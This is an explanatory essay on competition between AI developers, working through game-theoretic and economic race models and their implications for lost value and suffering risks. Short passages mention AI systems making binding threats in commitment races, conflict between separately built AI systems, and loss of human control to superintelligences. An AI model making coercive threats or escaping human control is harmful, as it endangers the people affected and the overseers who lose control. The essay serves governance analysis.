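# Competition between AI developers as a cause of lost value and of suffering risks

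## What a race between AI developers can cost

Several companies, and a few states behind them, are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work. They compete for customers, staff and capital, and the states also compete for military advantage. This competition is a race when each developer gains by being ahead and so moves faster than they would all choose together. A race between states is harder to restrain than one between companies, because a government can force companies to keep an agreement and nobody can easily force a great power to do so.

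Writers on AI governance claim that a race between developers reduces the value that all parties could have shared. They also claim that it raises the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth so far, which is called a suffering risk, or s-risk. Both claims often appear in the same essay, but a reader can accept the first and doubt the second.

### Surplus, and how a race destroys it

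Suppose two developers could agree on a shared pace, slow enough for safety work to keep up. At that pace, AI brings a value of 100, with a 5% chance that a disaster destroys all of it, so the expected value is 95. Without an agreement, they race, which raises the chance of losing everything to 20% and wastes 10 on duplicated and rushed work, whether or not the disaster happens. The expected value is then 80 − 10 = 70.

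The gap of 25 is the surplus, the value the parties could gain by agreeing. If they never agree, the race destroys all of it. If they settle on a half-measure worth 85, they gain 15 of the 25 and lose the other 10. These figures are invented, and most of the empirical dispute is about the real ones.

A race can leave both sides worse off than a deal would, even if nobody neglects safety. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has an even chance of winning, so the expected value of racing is 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about species diversity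 and large animals than about the number of insects. A deal could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists would miss least. Each side might value that deal at about 60, which is 10 more than the expected value of racing.

The example depends on both sides having diminishing returns, so that the first things they secure matter most to them. Tomasik also describes an agent that values resources by their square. If the total resources are M, this agent prefers an even chance of getting everything (worth half of M² on average) to a guaranteed half (worth a quarter of M²). With such an agent there may be no surplus to destroy, but Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

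A fair count of the surplus a race destroys also has to include people outside the race, who would share in any disaster and would otherwise benefit from cheap products. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to reduce s-risks, concedes that ordinary market competition makes companies worse off and their customers better off. By that reasoning, a race could shrink the developers' own surplus while the rest of the world gained. The essay answers that faster innovation is good only where the product is both beneficial and not risky, and that general AI fails this test.

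### Why suffering risks need separate treatment

If one percentage point of the race's 20% chance of disaster were instead a chance of an outcome worth −10,000, the expected value of racing would fall by 100, from 70 to −30, and it would be better if nobody built anything. Halving that 1% chance would then be worth 50, while removing the remaining 19% chance of ordinary disaster would be worth only 19.

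Ordinary losses are limited: in the first version of the example, the worst outcome is that the parties end up with nothing, apart from the wasted 10. Suffering has no such limit, so even a small probability of it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The result therefore depends heavily on the figures chosen. If the suffering is counted as −1,000 instead of −10,000, the race is still worth 60. The choice between those two figures is partly moral, because it depends on how much happiness a person thinks can make up for a given amount of suffering. The probability is at least as uncertain. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than human extinction.

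Definitions of "suffering risk" vary. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, wrote of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) requires suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. The difference matters because a thousand settled planets, each with as much misery as present-day Earth, would contain far more suffering than has occurred so far, yet many people would call that future acceptable.

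An s-risk is also different from an existential risk, which threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The same 2016 essay describes a hypothetical event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity's prospects would hardly be ruined, but the amount of suffering would still be enormous.

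DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by origin. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some large project, agential ones come from deliberate harm, and natural ones arise without anyone causing them. In all three cases, the victims need not be parties to the bargain, and they might be digital minds that nobody has built yet. Two developers could therefore make a deal that satisfies them both and still leaves such a risk in place, which is another reason to treat s-risks separately from surplus.

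### Three games two developers might be playing

Game theorists describe situations like these with small tables of payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, but the outcome can still be bad for every player. The payoffs below come from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), with the moves relabelled for two developers, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

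**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A races | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 0 instead of −1 if B holds back and −2 instead of −3 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −2, when each could have had −1 if neither raced. If developers are in this game, a promise to slow down is unreliable, because each would gain by breaking it. They need a limit that binds every developer, with a penalty for racing. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would be enough.

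**Chicken**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A races | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If developers were in this game, racing together would be the worst outcome for both, but each would want the other to yield. In two of the equilibria, one side races and the other gives way. In the third, each side leaves its choice to chance. With these payoffs, each then races one time in ten, and both race one time in a hundred. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Clifton worries that AI systems or their overseers could enter a similar commitment race, hurrying to make binding demands or threats before the other side does.

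**Stag Hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In an AI race with this structure, both developers do best if both hold back, and neither then has a reason to race. Both racing is also an equilibrium, and fear that the other will race can keep them in it. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections that let each developer see the other holding back could be enough to sustain restraint, without penalties.

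Clifton draws on earlier work on social dilemmas to separate two motives for racing. Greed is the desire to gain by racing when a rival holds back, and fear is the desire to avoid the loss from holding back when a rival races. Players have both motives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only greed in Chicken, and only fear in the Stag Hunt.

Writers disagree about which game best describes a race to build advanced AI. Tomasik calls the race for the first AGI a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, though he adds that the parties can reward or punish each other at many steps along the way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) face a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. They assume, as the United States might in deciding to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their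 survival first. They argue that, on those same assumptions, a race makes great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so cooperation is the better choice. The two views differ on whether racing while the rival holds back is worth more than mutual restraint. If it is, each side has reason to race even when it is confident that the other will hold back.

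Developers may be racing because they have misread their payoffs. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, distinguishes incentives that really form a race from people who are merely racing. It compares the second case to groups straining to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get them. If the prize harms whoever wins it, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does. The developers then face no dilemma, and better information would stop them from racing.

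### Competition now and conflict later

People often confuse two contests that may be years apart. Developers are competing now to build AI systems, and the finished systems, or governments and companies equipped with them, might later come into conflict. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* is about the later contest, particularly bargaining failure, in which every party ends up worse off than under some agreement they could have reached.

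Alignment, in the sense of getting an AI system to do what its developer wants, would not remove this danger. Torges compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe.

A race between developers and a conflict between their AI systems can each happen without the other. Developers might race recklessly until one won outright, leaving no rival to fight. They might also agree to proceed slowly and carefully, but build separate systems that clash a decade later. Torges does give a reason to expect a connection. Systems trained in isolation by separate teams are more likely to disagree about which offers are fair and which threats are bluffs. In a close race, each developer may also lock in its design before it can see its rival's. He suggests that developers either make their systems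 compatible or build a single system jointly, but both will be difficult for rivals who are not on speaking terms. Racing now may well make later conflict more likely, but evidence that developers are skimping on safety does not establish that it will.

How the first contest ends also shapes the second. In a unipolar outcome one actor dominates, and in a multipolar outcome several comparable powers remain. Clifton's first thought is that a unipolar outcome is safer, at least once the dominant actor is secure, because that actor has nobody left to fight. But he doubts it is that simple, because scholars of international relations have long argued over which distributions of power are safest. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, leans towards a multipolar outcome, arguing that humans are less likely to lose power altogether if there are several superintelligences. Clifton's argument is about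 war among AI-equipped powers, while the paper's is about human disempowerment, and a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

### Where the claim came from

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, supplied most of the early material. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he argued that space colonization would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it. He connected that worry with races in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (October 2013). There he argued that war and races lead to "lost surplus", and that AI built in a hurry is less likely to include safeguards against suffering within its own computations. He was unsure how much of the lost surplus would be permanent. His essay on cooperation and arms races followed in December.

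The first formal model of an AI race also appeared in October 2013, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that competing teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied in a later version of his December essay that they would not share what they learned about making AI more capable either. That would slow the race, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

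Bostrom also favoured starting collaboration early, before anyone knows who stands to benefit most from it. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of those pages, Miles Brundage objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI progress turning out to be easy.

Clifton's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, shifted attention to the later contest, in which powerful AI systems, or the people using them, threaten and bargain with one another. Much of the present case for a link between AI competition and s-risks comes from that line of work and includes fairly little about racing itself.

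### What could show that racing is the cause

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster becomes more likely as a team skimps on precautions, so their model cannot be evidence that it does. If the assumption holds, the model can show when rivals would choose to skimp, and by how much. Conceptual arguments can establish that racing could lead to some harm, and can expose a missing step, but they are a poor source of probabilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* offers an acknowledged guess that a future shaped by an AGI race would be "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%" worse than a cautious one.

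Experiments are the best tool for isolating a cause, since the experimenter can vary competition and hold everything else fixed. They are less realistic, however, because the players may be volunteers with small sums at stake, or language models acting as heads of government. Races in science and in other industries involve real careers and real money, but a biologist who loses a race to publish loses a paper, which limits the comparison with AI. The record of the AI developers themselves concerns the right actors, but there is no record of how the same companies would have acted without rivals. When a company shortens its safety testing, it is therefore hard to tell whether it is chasing a competitor or has found the tests useless.

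Any of these kinds of evidence can help show whether racing destroys surplus. The evidence on s-risks is much weaker because, by definition, nobody has yet observed suffering on that scale. Experiments and case histories can test only the early steps toward it, such as whether competition leads developers to drop safeguards, so researchers have to rely on argument for the later steps.

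## Models in which rivals trade safety for speed

### Waste without danger

Firms competing for a prize can together spend most of its value, even when nothing dangerous is at stake. Economists often study this with a contest that Gordon Tullock described in 1980. Each firm chooses how much to spend and doesn't get the money back, whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning the single prize equals its share of total spending.

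Suppose n firms compete for a prize worth V. If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is Vx/(x + Y) − x. One more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)², so the firm keeps spending until that figure falls to 1. When all the firms are alike, Y equals (n − 1)x, which gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each firm therefore spends (n − 1)V/n², and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize.

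With three firms and a prize of 90, each firm spends 20. Together they spend 60 of the 90, leaving each an expected profit of 10. If they agreed to spend almost nothing and draw lots, each could expect 30. But no firm gains by spending less on its own. If one cut its spending to 10, its chance of winning would drop from a third to a fifth, and its expected profit from 10 to 8.

Two firms waste half the prize in this way, and ten firms waste nine-tenths. The waste is greater when a small advantage in spending has a large effect on who wins. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives a general version of the model, in which each firm's chance depends on its spending raised to a power R. With R at 1.5 instead of 1, the same three firms spend 30 each, which uses up the whole prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* notes that players in laboratory contests often spend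 more than the equilibrium amount, so real people may waste even more.

Lobbying for a licence fits this model well, because the money affects only who gets the licence. AI research fits less well, because a developer that comes second still has an AI model to sell, so some of its spending has created value.

### A race whose winner may cause a disaster

The Tullock contest does not include safety. Armstrong and colleagues added it in their 2013 model, which most later work on AI races builds on or disputes.

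"Racing to the Precipice" describes a model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI is used, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

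A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If the maximum skill μ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. If μ is close to zero, the team that skimps most wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

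The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, not even its own. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is now more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at s = μ/(en), which makes the probability of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

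If each team knows its own skill, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less skilled teams take more risk because they rarely win, so their own carelessness rarely harms them. The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when it is above.

If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, again capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team doesn't try. Averaged over all possible leads, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus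 (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ is greater than e.

With μ at 1.5, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 25% | 70% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 52% | 75% | 30% |

These risks reduce the teams' own expected payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study promises by AI firms to share exceptional profits. For n firms with enmity e, it gives each firm's expected payoff as the expected safety level multiplied by 1/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)/n. When two teams with enmity of 1 know only their own skill, expected safety is 0.5 and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had agreed on complete safety, each could have expected 0.5, so the race destroys half of the value they could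 have expected.

### When rivals, enmity and information raise the danger

Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous. When nobody knows anyone's skill, each team is less likely to win if there are more teams, so it is less likely to be harmed by its own skimping on safety, but it gains just as much from skimping. When skill is public, adding teams tends to put the second team closer behind the leader.

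The exception occurs when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only unskilled teams skimp on safety in that setting, and the most skilled of five teams is rarely unskilled. If the teams could see each other's skill, the same change would raise the probability from about 10% to 22%.

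More enmity never makes the race safer, but it sometimes makes no difference, for instance when μ is so high that all the teams choose complete safety anyway. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that trust between teams, shared technology and joint projects would all help. However, their formulas suggest that trust can't always eliminate the risk. When two teams each know only their own skill and μ is 1.5, the probability of disaster is still about 15% as enmity approaches zero, whereas it falls to zero in the other two settings. A team that hardly minds losing still has a reason to compete, because the rival that beats it might be less careful.

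Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's skill than when they know their own or everyone's. In the first column of the table, the risk doubles when teams learn their own skill. If they also learn their rivals' skill, the risk rises from 50% to 52% at full enmity but falls from 33% to 30% at half enmity. Knowing everyone's skill is dangerous when two teams are close, while knowing only their own is dangerous when all the teams happen to be unskilled, which becomes unlikely as μ or the number of teams grows.

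Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, and what they call decisiveness sets how steeply it rises. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20.

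When small leads count for little, states have less reason to cut corners, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of openness. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, openness mainly lets states that are far apart in capability discover the gap and compete less. Openness can also help in models where developers can change pace as they go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) summarises one such model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

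Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force could not see the Soviet arsenal but believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This case fits the model, but only one such case illustrates each combination of openness and distance between rivals, and nobody has measured how decisive any of these races was.

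They also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by testing an unsafe system before the race ends. Each state's precautions then protect against only part of the danger, and some of the benefit goes to its rival. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both contribute equally to the danger, then each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case. This version may describe AI better than the original, since developers test and release many systems before anyone could be said to have won.

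### Races in which developers copy success

The teams in these models work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. Developers may take many steps to reach the final prize, but the basic strategies are to take precautions at every step or at none. Careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have gained.

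If the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way, we can measure each developer's payoff as its expected share of the prize multiplied by how fast it gets there. In this example, carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% chance of a setback. Two careful developers get 0.5 each. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize sooner but keeps it only 40% of the time, so it gets 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, while its careful rival gets almost nothing. Two careless developers get 0.3 each, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

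For other figures, two careful developers do better than two careless ones when the setback risk p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is speed. But copying favours careful development only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With a speed of 1.5, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers drift towards carelessness although they would all gain from care. Part of the zone is a Stag Hunt. At a setback risk of 70%, for example, a careless developer facing a careful one gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by being careful too. Assurance that its rival will take care might then be enough to make a developer careful, but at 60% it would not be.

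Above the dilemma zone, developers learn to be careful without regulation. Below it, carelessness gives the highest average payoff, and Han and colleagues warn that rules against carelessness could do harm. That warning needs a large qualification, because they measure social welfare by the developers' own average payoff. A 30% chance of disaster might therefore count as a good bet even if it would be terrible for bystanders. They checked that the thresholds stay the same if developers share the setback among themselves, but this still leaves out harm to everyone else.

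Adding developers widens the dilemma zone, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then wins. When the prize is distant, developers depend mainly on the income from each step, and careful strategies usually win out. Any remaining conflict between individual and group interests can then be that developers take less risk than would be best for them as a group.

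Two follow-up papers examined remedies for the short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) modelled careful developers who could punish careless rivals by slowing them down, but only by giving up some of their own speed. If the punishment stops a careless rival completely, careful development can prevail throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment can also hold back innovation where the risk is low. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid that problem in several of the scenarios studied. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that voluntary agreements could also work without over-regulation, provided that developers who break their promises face sanctions.

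### Cheaper computing power

AI developers need large amounts of computing power (compute), and governments can influence its price through taxes, subsidies and export rules. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in a Tullock contest.

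How a change in the price of compute affects the risk of disaster depends on three numbers. Safety grows at a rate α with the compute that a developer devotes to it, and performance grows at a rate β with the compute devoted to performance. The third number, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller.

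If cheaper compute leads each developer to double what it spends on both safety and capability, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, that factor is 0.71, so the extra compute makes the developer less safe. If θ is 0 instead, the factor is 1.41 and the developer becomes safer. The case for making compute more expensive therefore depends on whether safety work can keep up with capability, and nobody has a reliable figure for θ in advanced AI.

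A subsidy for a single developer can also help or harm, depending on its size. A small subsidy may only intensify the race, but a very large one leaves the rivals with little hope of winning, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. This result depends on the prize for winning being fixed. A developer that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible might use the subsidy to go faster.

Jensen and colleagues modelled a government subsidy for the most careful developer, meaning the one that believes safety is hardest to achieve. They found that the subsidy lowers the risk of disaster when this developer is much more careful than its rivals and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference is modest, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely, partly because a less careful rival may respond to a stronger competitor by cutting its own safety spending. They solved the model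 by computer for many sets of values, so these findings are patterns in its behaviour, not proved theorems.

### Many small firms or a few large ones

Tullock's formula implies that rivals together spend more on winning as their number grows. If an industry's total resources are fixed, this leaves less for other uses. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

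They also found that a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain from it only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that every firm would lose 100 in a disaster, a success would earn the winner 60 and the others nothing, and the chance of disaster is 50% whoever wins. Winning is worth 30 − 50 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But losing to a rival is worth −50. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, a firm that stays out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar outcome in a model where firms choose when to invest.

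Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer if the number of firms is below the same critical number, but with more firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Gan also found that adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated. These results agree with most of the earlier models and give some support to mergers as a safety measure, although the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model shows that having fewer rivals is not always safer.

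### How realistic the assumptions are

All these models make winning much better than losing, and most of their pessimistic results depend on that gap. Suppose that in the Tullock contest, 60 of the 90 were split equally among the three firms regardless of who won. They would then compete only for the remaining 30 and spend a total of 20, a third of what they spent before.

Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a winner-takes-all race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first state to build AGI would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage over the others. RAND, a research organisation, has modelled when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one, and warns that governments could overreact to leads that would soon fade. Developers act on what they expect to win, so a false belief that the winner takes all could still be dangerous.

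The assumption that safety slows development is probably true of some precautions, such as a month of testing before release, but it is less clear for others. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. When customers can tell how safe a product is, competition may reward safety work. It is less likely to reward protection against a rare catastrophe, since a product can sell well for years without anyone discovering that it lacks this protection.

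The least realistic assumption is that developers choose a safety level only once. In reality, they can watch each other, retaliate, and change course after a warning. Han and colleagues included developers who begin carefully and then copy their rival's previous move. This strategy encourages cooperation in many repeated games, but it made no difference to the outcome of the short AI race, because nearly all the value lies in a final prize that the careless developer reaches first. Longer races leave more room for restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how human players behave in a race of several rounds.

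### What users gain from competition

Most of these models leave out the people who use AI, although ordinary market competition benefits customers at the companies' expense. Gan excludes services to customers from the laboratories' payoffs and notes that the best pace for the laboratories is not the best pace for society.

Suppose 100 people value an AI service at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100, and serving each one costs 20. A monopolist earns most by charging 60. Forty people buy the service, the monopolist makes a profit of 1,600, and the buyers gain 800 in total because most would have paid more than 60. If competition pushes the price down to 20, eighty people buy, the firms make no profit, and the buyers gain 3,200. An account that included only the firms would show a loss of 1,600, although total value rises from 2,400 to 3,200.

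AI prices have fallen steeply for a given level of performance. Competition does not explain the whole fall, since better chips and methods would also have lowered a monopolist's costs. But a monopolist would have passed on less of the saving. If the cost of serving each person in the example fell from 20 to 10, the monopolist would lower its price only from 60 to 55, while competing firms would lower theirs from 20 to 10.

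These gains have to be weighed against the added danger. Suppose the monopolist has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the whole value of the market. Competition would still be better for firms and users together unless it raised that chance above about 29%. But if the disaster also cost people outside the market 50,000, competition would be worse once the chance passed 6.4%.

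## Models in which rivals can slow down and speed up

In several recent models, developers can respond to a rival's pace, or at least choose to wait or pause. The models give different results on whether rivals would restrain themselves and whether seeing what the others are doing helps them.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and this hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold.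 The hazard comes from existing systems, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the more advanced firm.

Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. When both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows by α − β a year.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, at any distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace, advancing together at speed g, they run no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). The discounted value of those profits is 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit. If they race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard shrinks the expected future in the same way that discounting does, so the value is 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good as racing when

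r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ.

The discount rate cancels, which leaves λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose safety can advance half as fast as the firms can, so g is 0.5, and racing together would raise profits by 10% a year. Joint pacing would then lower annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so it benefits the firms once the hazard it spares them, the chance of losing everything, reaches 5% a year.

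A hazard of 5% is enough to make both firms prefer joint pacing, but racing is still an equilibrium. If a rival will race whatever happens, a firm that is level with it gains no safety by slowing down, because the hazard then depends on the rival's more advanced systems. A firm that is ahead can gain some safety by waiting at the threshold while its rival catches up, but it gives up growth in its own profits at the full rate α, since its rival advances in any case. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing at all times remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% a year if α is 30% and β is 20%.

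With these figures, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is below 5%, both racing and pacing are equilibria from 5% to 15%, and pacing is the only equilibrium above 15%. These results are for strategies that depend only on current capabilities and safety, not on past actions. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, the leader waits for it if safety is close enough, and then both keep to the threshold.

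The bargaining problem depends on the level of hazard. Below 5%, racing is worth more to the firms than pacing, so a race destroys none of their own surplus. Fudenberg and Koh count only profits, so everybody else may still lose. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about wider losses. Between 5% and 15%, the firms are in something like a Stag Hunt. With a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 10%, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit and racing 6.7 times. A race then destroys a third of the value the firms could have had, and neither firm can prevent that by slowing down alone.

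An agreement can also come too late. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to wait for safety to catch up while the old hazard continues. In the same example, waiting is worthwhile only if safety would catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, both firms do better by continuing to race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower boundary falls from 5% to 2% and the upper from 15% to 6%, because firms that keep to the pace of safety research give up less growth.

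### How much speed competition adds

Gan tries to measure how much faster developers go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute between capability research, safety research and services to customers. The main starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan defines full speed as half of all compute going to capability research. At that speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe.

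Two forces make the developers go faster than they would if they decided jointly. First, a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three have at stake, so a developer that speeds up bears only a third of the expected loss it causes. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, the developers are competing for a commercial prize, and in the model a year's head start raises a developer's chance of winning it from a third to 55%.

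Gan then removes these forces separately and together. The common rule sets the research share that gives the three developers the highest joint payoff.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

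A research share of 0.06% can still be a substantial amount of compute, because total compute in the model doubles every six months and is almost 3,000 times as large after 69 months. If the common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the lowest probability of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47%.

Safety spending reduces risk much less without a speed limit. In Gan's model, when every developer's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of compute, racing developers raise their research share to 75%, the highest share then possible, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

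The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

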